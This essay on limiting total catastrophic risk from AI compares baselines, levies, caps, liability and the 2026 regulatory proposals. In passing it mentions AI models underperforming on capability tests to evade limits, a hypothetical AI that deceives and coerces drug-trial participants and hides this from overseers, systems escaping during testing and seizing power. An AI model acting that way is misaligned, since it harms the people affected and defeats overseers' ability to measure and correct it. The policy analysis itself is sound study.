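A company can miss a gradual rise in risk if it keeps updating its point of comparison. Chen and Alaga (2025) describe two baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

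The next table uses invented numbers for the annual risk of a catastrophic biological attack. The risk is 0.10% with 2023 technology, and each new model adds 0.05 percentage points.

| Model | Added risk, post-AI baseline | Added risk, pre-AI baseline | Annual risk of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.05 points | 0.05 points | 0.15% |
| 2nd | 0.05 points | 0.10 points | 0.20% |
| 3rd | 0.05 points | 0.15 points | 0.25% |
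| 10th | 0.05 points | 0.50 points | 0.60% |
| 20th | 0.05 points | 1.00 point | 1.10% |

Suppose every company refuses to release a model that adds more than 0.1 points of risk. With a post-AI baseline, all 20 models pass and the risk ends up eleven times as high as in 2023, whereas with a pre-AI baseline the third model fails. Three developers each releasing three models a year would reach the twentieth in a little over two years.

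A pre-AI baseline also has a drawback, since it can lead the rule to block a model that adds no risk. Suppose a 21st model is no more dangerous than the 20th and adds nothing to the risk of an attack. Compared with 2023, it would still appear to add a full point, so the rule would block it even though doing so achieved nothing. But a regulator deciding whether the industry as a whole has created too much risk needs the pre-AI baseline, because it shows how much danger has built up. The post-AI baseline shows only how much one more release adds.

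Chen and Alaga found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They recommend that developers make this clear, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Anthropic now uses both kinds of comparison. Its threshold for new types of biological weapons gives an example baseline of a world with only the best models of 2023, while its analysis of marginal risk takes rivals' current systems into account. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk rivals have already created.

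A company that uses a post-AI baseline can fail to count a danger that AI models create. Meta's 2025 critical threshold, for example, applied to a model only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model." If companies A and B release equally dangerous models on the same day, an attacker who lacked one could use the other. Neither model would then meet the threshold, even though the attack would be impossible without at least one of them.

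### The European transport rule

European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but in a way that keeps standards from slipping. Williams and colleagues explain that under the principle known by the French acronym GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

For example, if the best existing railway signaling system has an annual accident risk of 0.2%, a new one with a risk of 0.3% fails the standard. If engineers then build one with a risk of 0.1%, the next must be at least as safe as that. The standard can stay the same or become stricter, but a careless manufacturer can't loosen it for everyone else. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

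The transport rule also forbids even small increases in risk, so it would have stopped the first of the 20 models in the last table. This may be reasonable for a railway, where a new signaling system usually does the same job as the one it replaces. But AI developers release models that can do new things, some of which will be dangerous. A rule that allowed no added risk could block most major advances, including many whose benefits would justify a small risk.

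Nor would such a rule limit the total, since, like a per-developer threshold, it would let any number of new developers enter the market.

### How a levy would differ from these clauses

The clauses in company frameworks relax a duty but don't pay anyone for being safer. A relative levy would create quite different incentives after a rival became careless. Suppose the levy charges each developer $10 billion for every percentage point its risk is above the mean of the others, and pays a rebate at the same rate if its risk is below that mean. If C's risk rises from 0.6% to 1.0% and A stays at 0.2%, A's rebate rises from $3 billion to $5 billion. If A also adds 0.4 points, its rebate is only $1 billion, so relaxing its safeguards would lose it $4 billion. Under a clause like OpenAI's, relaxing them could save A money.

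The levy would therefore discourage the sudden drop in standards that the clauses could trigger. A ranking prize would do less to prevent that drop because it only requires A to remain safer than another developer, like OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival.

The gradual build-up of risk carries over more directly to a levy against the average. If every developer adds 0.05 points of risk, the payments don't change, just as each of the 20 models passes a test with a post-AI baseline. The clauses are useful evidence of how easily a benchmark can move with the industry, but not of how much safety work developers would do for a rebate, since no company has ever received one under them.

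Under a levy, a government assessor would also compare the companies' risks, instead of the companies doing it themselves. A company that saves money by relaxing its safeguards has an incentive to believe that its rivals' safeguards are weak. The assessor wouldn't have that incentive, and could demand the test results and security details that companies keep from one another.

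## What would a limit on total AI risk consist of?

A levy based on how each developer's risk compares with the industry average lets total risk rise as long as every developer's risk rises together. To hold the total down, a government needs a limit that doesn't change with the average, and it first has to choose what to limit. Nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe, but assessors can estimate it or measure something simpler that tends to rise with it.

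| What the limit applies to | What assessors measure | How closely it tracks catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | The likelihood and severity of a given harm | Directly, but only as well as the estimates |
| Capability | Scores on tests of dangerous skills | Fairly closely, though harm also depends on safeguards and on who has access |
| Compute | The number of calculations in a model's training | Loosely |
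| Pace of research | Computing power spent on research, or waiting periods between models | Depends on how developers use the extra time |

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare limits on risk, capability and compute. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But it is a very rough guide to danger, so they would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. The EU's AI Act uses compute this way, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

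Capability is more closely tied to the danger, since a model that can't help anyone build a weapon won't cause a catastrophe that way. But the same capability does more harm if more people want to misuse it or if society is badly prepared. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely the harm was. A threshold set this way can be too strict.

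A risk threshold addresses likelihood directly. Koessler and colleagues consider it the best basis for decisions in theory, but they find risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis in practice. They recommend that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, work out which capabilities would push risk past it, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities.

Suppose 50 groups a year try to build a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The annual risk is then 0.05%. If the government accepts 0.1%, the capability threshold is the point at which a model doubles each group's chance. This threshold is unreliable because nobody knows how many groups will try. If only five try, a model at the threshold brings the annual risk to 0.01%, a tenth of the limit. If 500 try, it brings the risk to 1%, ten times the limit.

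### How well can anyone estimate the risk?

Other dangerous industries use numerical limits. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's annual risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further precautions is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

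Engineers can support such figures with failure records for individual parts, but AI has no comparable record. To be 95% confident from experience alone that a developer's annual risk is below 0.2%, an assessor would need about 1,500 years of one developer's work, or 150 years of ten developers' work, without a catastrophe. The systems would change beyond recognition long before then. An estimate therefore has to rest on tests, models of how harm might occur, and judgment.

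Assessors have gained more access to companies since 2024 but haven't yet produced reliable numerical estimates of risk. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published a risk report with the companies' cooperation, but the report gives no quantitative estimates. Under the project's plan to limit each company's risk, outside assessors would have the same access as an employee, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. Averaging evens out the assessors' individual errors but doesn't correct errors they all share.

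Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit set in advance still helps, because it makes it harder for a company to see its risk estimate and then decide that the figure is acceptable. But it also gives the company a stronger reason to produce a low estimate.

### From one developer to the total

A per-developer threshold doesn't cap total risk, because it doesn't limit the number of developers. If each developer poses an annual risk of 0.2%, five developers pose a total risk of about 1% and ten pose about 2%. The government would have to halve the threshold to keep the total at about 1% if the number of developers doubled.

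**A monthly limit also doesn't set how many months the risk can continue.** In an example from the AI Futures Project, three companies each incur an average risk of about 1% a month. The next table applies that rate to different cases, assuming the companies' risks are independent.

| Companies | Months | Total risk over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | about 42% |
| 3 | 30 | about 60% |
| 5 | 18 | about 60% |

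The project's target for total risk over the most dangerous period of AI development is about 40%, which fits a period of 18 months. A rule that slows developers down could easily stretch the period to 30 months, which would raise the total risk unless the extra time lowered the monthly risk. A regulator would therefore need a limit for the whole period as well as a monthly one. The project acknowledges that even a 1% monthly risk is enormously high by aviation standards, and that companies might still find it extremely difficult to achieve.

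### Dividing a cap

A cap sets a limit on total risk, then divides it among the developers. Suppose the government caps the combined annual risk of A, B and C at 0.9%, down from 1.2%. Removing 0.1 percentage points of risk costs A $2 billion, B $0.5 billion and C $1.5 billion. These costs, like the risks, are invented.

| | A's risk | B's risk | C's risk | Total risk | Cost of the safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
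| Before the cap | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | about 1.2% | none |
| Equal shares without trade | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | about 0.8% | $5 billion |
| Equal shares with trade | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | about 0.9% | $1.5 billion |

Equal shares give each developer an allowance of 0.3%. Without trade, C has to make most of the cuts, although B could make them for a third of the price. With trade, B makes all the cuts, and C buys the allowances that A and B don't need. Trade also uses up A's spare allowance, so total risk is 0.9% instead of 0.8%.

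In an auction, developers bid for all 0.9 points. Total risk ends up the same as with trade, but the money goes to the government. With these costs, the price would settle at $0.5 billion per 0.1 points, so the three developers would pay a total of $4.5 billion. Like an absolute charge, an auction makes developers pay for the risk that remains, and they would probably resist it for the same reason.

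Developers could use either market to hold back rivals, which is a bigger problem for AI than for most pollutants. Sulfur dioxide markets had many traders, most of whom gained little by keeping others out. In an AI race, A might refuse to sell to C because C would use the allowance to overtake A. A rich developer might buy allowances and leave them unused. A regulator could limit how many allowances any developer holds, or require developers to give back the ones they don't use.

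Trade also depends on accurate estimates of the seller's risk. If the assessors believe that B has reached 0.1% when its true risk is 0.3%, B sells allowances it should have kept. C uses them, and total risk is about 1.1%, which exceeds the 0.9% cap. Assessors would have to examine developers with allowances to sell most closely.

### Newcomers and foreign developers

If the limit were divided equally among companies, each would have an incentive to split in two and claim a second allowance. Dividing it according to past risk would be worse, because the companies that had posed the most risk would get the largest allowances.

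If a fourth developer, D, enters under equal shares, the government can cut everyone's allowance from 0.3% to 0.225%, or it can reserve part of the total for newcomers in advance. With an auction or trade, D has to buy an allowance, which raises the price but doesn't change the total. That is a clear improvement on the relative levy, which could pay D to enter, though it also protects companies that already have money.

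Foreign developers are harder to include in the limit. Suppose the United States wants to keep worldwide risk below 1.2% a year, and foreign developers account for 0.3 percentage points of that. American developers can then share the remaining 0.9 points. If foreign risk rises to 0.8 points, American developers have only 0.4 left. Few governments would accept a limit that tightens on their own developers as foreign rivals speed up.

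The AI Futures Project suggests the opposite adjustment. It would set the American limit at a level the country could achieve alone, tighten it if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China accelerated. That looks more realistic, but if China accelerated, both countries could add to total risk. The limit would be absolute among American companies but would depend partly on what China did.

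### Prices or quantities?

The economist Martin Weitzman compared charges with caps in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A charge fixes the price developers pay for each additional unit of harm but leaves the total amount of harm uncertain, while a cap fixes the total and leaves the cost of meeting it uncertain. Regulators who knew all the costs could reach the same result either way, so the choice matters only when they may be wrong about those costs.

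The year-one total is 1.2%. Suppose the regulator expects the first cuts to be cheap and each later one to cost more, and therefore judges a cut of 0.5 points to be best. It can cap the total at 0.7% or charge developers $1 billion per 0.1 points of risk. If every cut then costs $0.4 billion more per 0.1 points than expected, developers facing the charge cut only 0.3 points, while developers under the cap still cut 0.5 and pay the extra cost.

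| | Total risk | Loss if each 0.1 points does the same harm | Loss if harm rises steeply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.9% | none | $0.9 billion |
| Cap | 0.7% | $0.4 billion | $0.1 billion |

Each loss is the gap between a policy's result and the result the regulator would have chosen if it had known the true cost. When harm is even, 0.3 points is the right cut, and the cap makes developers overspend. When harm rises steeply, the extra 0.2 points of risk under the charge are very damaging, and the cap comes much closer than the charge to the best result.

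The general comparison needs three quantities. Let k be how fast the cost of another unit of risk reduction rises as developers cut more, h how fast the harm avoided by another unit falls, and u the regulator's error about the cost, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². If costs are higher than expected by u, then

- the ideal response is to cut u/(h + k) less;
- developers facing a charge cut u/k less;
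- developers under a cap don't change their cut at all.

Missing the ideal cut by d units loses ½(h + k)d². Putting in the two misses, subtracting and averaging over u gives

average advantage of a charge over a cap = σ²(k − h)/(2k²)

A charge is better than a cap when k is greater than h, and worse when k is smaller. In the table's steep case, k is 0.2 and h is 0.6 (measured in billions of dollars and tenths of a point), so a cap is better.

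Under the formula, a charge is better than a cap even when the risk is catastrophic. The result depends on h, which measures how quickly the harm from each extra unit of risk rises as total risk grows, and not on how large the harm is. An extra 0.1 percentage points of annual risk adds the same expected harm whether the risk starts at 0.2% or at 1.2%, so h is zero.

Weitzman's setup, though, treats a developer's cost of cutting risk as a cost to society. It doesn't account for a race, where much of what an AI developer gives up by holding back is the prize for winning, which a rival then collects. If that prize turns out to be larger than expected, developers facing a charge will take more risk, even though society gains almost nothing from it. The amount of risk should instead stay where it was, as it does under a cap.

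The cost of holding back and the danger from AI may also rise together. If AI becomes more powerful than anyone expected, holding back costs developers more and a mistake does more damage. Robert Stavins found in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (1996) that such a correlation favors a cap. With h at zero, a cap does better whenever each extra dollar of cost comes with more than 50 cents of extra expected harm. A charge could match the cap only if the regulator kept raising the rate.

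The case for a limit is also stronger when the regulator controls pace instead of estimated risk. In Gan's model, an extra month of delay prevents far more harm when labs are racing than once they have slowed down, but costs them the same either way. Weitzman's formula favors a quantity limit under these conditions. So economics gives fairly good support to a limit on AI, but mainly because labs are racing and speed is dangerous, not just because the possible disaster is large.

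### Limiting the wrong thing

The theory assumes that regulators can measure whatever they limit. With AI, a cap on total risk can only limit the assessors' estimate of it. If they underestimate every developer's risk by a factor of three, a cap of 1% allows an actual risk of 3%. Under a charge on risk, developers would pay only a third of what they should because of the same error.

Simpler measures fail in other ways. Suppose the government limits the compute for a training run, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After three years, the limit allows a model that would have needed eight times as much compute when the limit was set. A limit on test scores gives a company a reason to make its model underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested skills and having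 AI systems review the company's work, but nobody has tried these methods under a binding limit.

Regulators may also misjudge where the danger lies. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) questions the common assumption that an AI able to improve itself would do so. He warns that limits aimed at unlikely dangers could draw attention away from more serious ones and hold back innovation, "or even impede breakthroughs that could help to make AI safe." A regulator could reduce this problem by using several measures at once, but that would mean more rules and more chances to block harmless work.

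### What people proposed in 2026

The AI Futures Project's proposals go furthest toward limiting risk itself. The project would start with whatever the government could enforce quickly and add more precise rules later:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, for instance by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable;
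- as an alternative to those shares, a rule that companies may use AI in their own research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier;
- finally, a maximum level of risk for each company, based on the outside assessors' estimates.

Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, since much research is both. To enforce the safety share, the project would require companies to publish nearly everything they produced with it. A company that used the share to improve its models would do all the work and give its competitors the results. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid revealing them.

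A fixed share gains time mostly while systems are still fairly weak. The nine-month rule has a larger effect later, because old models fall further behind when progress is fast. The risk limit could do better than either, since a company could meet it by using a slower but safer design, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. But it relies on judgment, and the project admits that companies would press the assessors for lower estimates. A hostile government could also punish a company by finding it too risky, which is harder to do with a rule about computing power that applies equally to everyone.

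Anthropic's proposals became stricter over the year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would examine models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the risk was unacceptable.

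By September, Amodei had decided that testing wasn't enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that this was because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors, and because the OpenAI system that attacked Hugging Face showed what a more capable one might do. He asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress," with government help where there were legal obstacles. He thought an extra year or two before systems reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it well.

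In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. The law would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks. The law would also let a government agency stop a company from training a model whose safeguards hadn't kept up with its capabilities. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei had considered limiting compute for research but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

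OpenAI's plans include weaker enforcement. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic processes, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the blueprint's proposed outside evaluator could not block a release. At the end of November, OpenAI called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and for proof of sufficient safeguards before each new step in capability, but it named no agency to enforce them. The commentator Stephen Downes thought this amounted to no limits at all. That seems too harsh, since a company could fail to prove its safeguards were sufficient, though it is unclear who would then stop the company.

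| Proposal | What it would limit | Who could stop a developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, risk limit | Estimated risk per company per month | The government, using outside assessors |
| Anthropic, June | Release of models that fail tests for four dangers | The government |
| Amodei, November | Training and release above capability thresholds; use of new models in AI research | A government agency |
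| OpenAI, November | Capability relative to people | Not specified |

None of these proposals sets a limit on total risk and divides it among developers. A common speed limit would slow every developer, and Gan's estimates suggest this could greatly reduce total risk. But new developers could still enter, and capability thresholds apply to one model at a time. The AI Futures Project comes closest, because it derives a monthly figure for three companies from a target for the whole period, though it would still need a rule for a fourth company.

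### Incumbents, lost benefits and China

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the competing companies design the limits. A limit that keeps companies in their current order benefits the leader most, and Anthropic was ahead when it asked everyone to slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) later reported one group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier.

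This is a good reason to have a public agency set the limit and auction allowances instead of giving them to existing companies, but a weaker reason to have no limit. Anthropic's delay of its own training also put it at some disadvantage, since Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A more serious drawback is that a limit could delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay means more people die of diseases that AI would have cured. But a limit on research needn't delay every benefit equally. Under the AI Futures Project's shares, 70% of computing power would still serve customers, who could use existing models for medicine. The loss would depend on how much the better models being postponed would add.

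A limit in one country also gives its rivals time to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. But Chinese companies learn partly from American models, so slower American progress would slow them too. And with present security, if American companies race to build the most capable system, a Chinese laboratory might steal it soon afterwards. These arguments support a temporary slowdown, especially if companies use it to improve security, but not an American cap that lasts for many years without China joining.

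### Does any rule in force limit the total?

No law or agreement in force in December 2026 limits the total risk from all AI developers. Most existing rules require a company to describe and manage its own risk. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled, though this may change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

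The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers the most companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its four points concern independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the arrangement as self-regulation.

The accord contained no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some. By December 31, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form a team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors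 have no deadline for finishing. Auditors can check whether all six companies follow their own standards without assessing whether the companies' combined risk is low enough.

The federal government has more power over individual releases. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI limited the release of one of its models at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this is licensing in practice.

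Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), says the administration regularly blocks releases without specifying its criteria. In principle, the government could use this power to limit total risk by refusing a release whenever the industry as a whole had become too dangerous. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government considers total risk, and developers can't plan for it. Control over releases also does little about a system that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

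| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditor, safety team, internal controls | The company |
| Federal access before release | Voluntary on paper | Access for the government up to 30 days early | The government, case by case |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | The company |
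| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | The company |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Safety framework, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | The company |
| EU code of practice | Companies choose whether to sign | Risk assessment and acceptance criteria for each model | The company, under EU supervision |

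The details of the California and New York laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit date comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). All three states rely on frameworks that the companies write themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who graded twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria, note that new laws increasingly use them to hold companies to account. A state can fine a developer for ignoring its framework, but a developer with a weak framework can comply by doing little.

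The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a limit. It offers developers a way to comply with the binding AI Act. Developers that sign it must set criteria for acceptable risk and may go ahead with a model only if it meets them. They can define those criteria mainly by capability, as Koessler and colleagues recommended. But the criteria apply to one developer at a time, so ten companies can each find their own risk acceptable and go ahead without anyone having to add the ten risks together.

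## Can liability hold total risk down?

A government that can't measure a developer's risk in advance can instead make the developer pay for harm after it occurs. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took less than reasonable care.

Strict liability is a charge on each developer's absolute level of risk, which courts collect after harm occurs. As long as developers can pay damages in full, their expected payments equal what they would pay under a correctly set risk charge. Those payments therefore rise even when every developer's risk rises together.

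Liability doesn't require anyone to estimate these risks, because a court adds up damage that has already happened. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) considers this its main advantage over a tax on risk. A tax suits climate change because a ton of carbon dioxide does much the same harm whoever emits it, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular ton. With AI, it is hard to say how much danger one decision adds, but often easier to trace an accident to the system that caused it.

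The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm. In its case for the bill, the institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence, and that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies.

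### Negligence and industry custom

Negligence can be partly relative, because courts consider industry custom when deciding what counts as reasonable care. Suppose A is the most careful of three developers, C is the least careful, and a court treats B's level of care as normal. Only C is then at fault, and A and B expect to pay nothing. If all three later drop the same safety test, the custom changes too, so A and B still expect to pay nothing even though total risk has risen.

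Since 1932, American courts have been able to hold a defendant liable for omitting a precaution even if its industry generally omitted it too. In *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Their crews missed the storm warnings because neither tug had a working radio. Radios weren't yet standard on such boats, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the tugs liable. It wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

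That ruling stops a company from excusing its carelessness by showing that the rest of its industry is just as careless, but it works best when a better precaution is already for sale, as radios were for tug owners. If no developer has found a reliable way to control a very capable system, a court can't point to one that a developer should have used. Weil argues that negligence therefore requires only well-established safety practices, while strict liability also rewards a developer for looking for new ones.

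In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan thinks this underrates negligence, because a court can find a developer careless for releasing a dangerous system at all. In a 1951 case about a cricket ball, a British judge wrote that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there. In the lawsuits Ramakrishnan found over models' dangerous behavior, developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

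This is a good reply about any one release, but it is less helpful for total risk. A tenth developer that is as careful as the other nine isn't negligent, even if the ten together create too much risk. Courts also have to find out what precautions developers take. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn that secrecy about testing and safety measures makes it hard to verify developers' claims or establish who should be liable.

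*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes moving further from strict liability. Private bodies overseen by the government would certify developers that opted in, and certification would protect them from lawsuits over customers' misuse. The total risk from such misuse would then depend on how strict the certification standards were and how many developers were certified.

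### A firm can lose only what it has

Suppose a firm is worth $800 billion. Bankruptcy limits its loss to that amount, so it faces at most 16% of the cost of a $5 trillion catastrophe. The table includes two real disasters for scale, using estimates cited in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025).

| Harm to outsiders | Most the firm can pay | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
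| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | $125 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $800 billion | 80% |
| $5 trillion | $800 billion | 16% |
| $16 trillion (the coronavirus pandemic in the United States) | $800 billion | 5% |
| Human extinction | nothing | 0% |

Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. If so, ordinary strict liability works best on the smaller part of the expected harm.

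Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule works better when damages could bankrupt a firm, because a careful firm may escape liability altogether. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a firm with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programs, and a catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage. Each total in the next table includes the program's cost and the expected loss from a catastrophe.

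| Safety program | Chance of catastrophe | Firm's total, strict liability | Firm's total if the court requires the advanced program | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | about $2 billion |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | about $1.1 billion |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

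Under strict liability, the firm chooses the basic program, because most of the benefit of anything better goes to people it could never compensate. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced program and owes nothing if a catastrophe happens. Neither rule leads it to choose the comprehensive program, which is best for society. If the court required that program, the firm would drop from the advanced program to the basic one and risk bankruptcy, since $60 million is less than $200 million. Real juries are less predictable, so each extra precaution might improve the firm's chances somewhat, which is the incentive Ramakrishnan emphasizes.

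### Punishing near misses

Weil's solution is for courts to award damages for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each another $20 million.

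That award is large enough only if the developer expected to be caught. If a system this dangerous had just a 10% chance of producing a near miss, a $2 billion award would cost the developer $200 million on average. The award would have to satisfy

chance of a near miss × punitive damages = chance of catastrophe × harm

which gives $20 billion in this case. A firm worth $800 billion could pay the required amount only if the chance of a near miss were at least 0.25%, slightly more than the chance of the catastrophe itself. Weil accepts that the scheme fails if warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger, are unlikely.

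Developers might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings without preventing a catastrophe. A company could train a system never to deceive trial participants without making it any less likely to seize power later. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes this problem and proposes larger damages for the kinds of accident whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. The proposal is sensible, but a jury would need to understand AI failures better than researchers do now to apply it.

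American law is another obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award a high multiple of the actual harm. In the drug-trial example, the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

One objection is that a jury can't know whether the risk was 0.2% or 0.002%. Weil replies that any regulator has to make a similar estimate, and has to do so before seeing how the system fails. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he adds that juries needn't be accurate in each case as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. But a few enormous errors could bankrupt a careful developer or let a reckless one escape liability.

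Ramakrishnan's more damaging objection is that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for risks, since a record of what they knew helps plaintiffs and can justify punitive damages. Under Weil's proposal, an internal test report estimating a 0.2% chance of catastrophe could become the basis for a $2 billion award. A developer that never ran the test would have no such report. The law could penalize developers for not testing, but it would then need rules about testing, which is part of what liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

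Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether subsidies can keep liability from discouraging useful releases. A model that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders, and its developer collects only a fraction of what it saves the defenders. If the developer has to pay for every attack, it may withhold a model that does more good than harm. Weil would subsidize AI work with large public benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't make the developer more willing to release that capability, and that a government is unlikely to run a subsidy precise enough to do so.

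### When the developer doubts the danger

Liability affects a developer's decisions through the amount it expects to pay. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a charge equal to the realized harm leads to the right decisions on testing and release if the developer and society agree about the risk, but not if the developer is more optimistic than society.

Suppose a regulator believes a system has a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $5 billion. The developer believes the chance is 0.1% and expects to pay $500 million. If the release would earn $2 billion, the developer goes ahead, even though it is rich enough to pay the full damages. The regulator could multiply the damages by ten, but that would be too harsh on a developer whose estimate was correct, and no multiple would deter a developer that was certain its system was safe.

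A regulator can instead tax developers before release, using its own estimate of the risk. But in this model the developer suffers some of the harm itself, so fear of that harm already restrains it. The right tax therefore depends on how worried the developer is, and one that is optimistic about the risk should pay more than a pessimistic one. Developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax, and the regulator couldn't tell which ones were pretending.

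Under the best policy in the model, a regulator limits how many people may use a risky system during a test, then approves or withdraws it according to the results. The regulator does not have to ask what developers believe. Even the best tax at the second stage is either zero or the system's entire price, which amounts to the same decision to approve or withdraw.

The model has only one developer, so it leaves out racing between developers. It also assumes that withdrawing a system ends the harm, which would be false if the system escaped during the test. Still, the argument about beliefs is strong, because people who start AI companies are probably more optimistic about their systems than the average person.

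### Would premiums follow risk or rank?

Compulsory insurance would partly replace the developer's beliefs with an insurer's. Weil would require cover that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or enough capital to insure itself, couldn't deploy the model.

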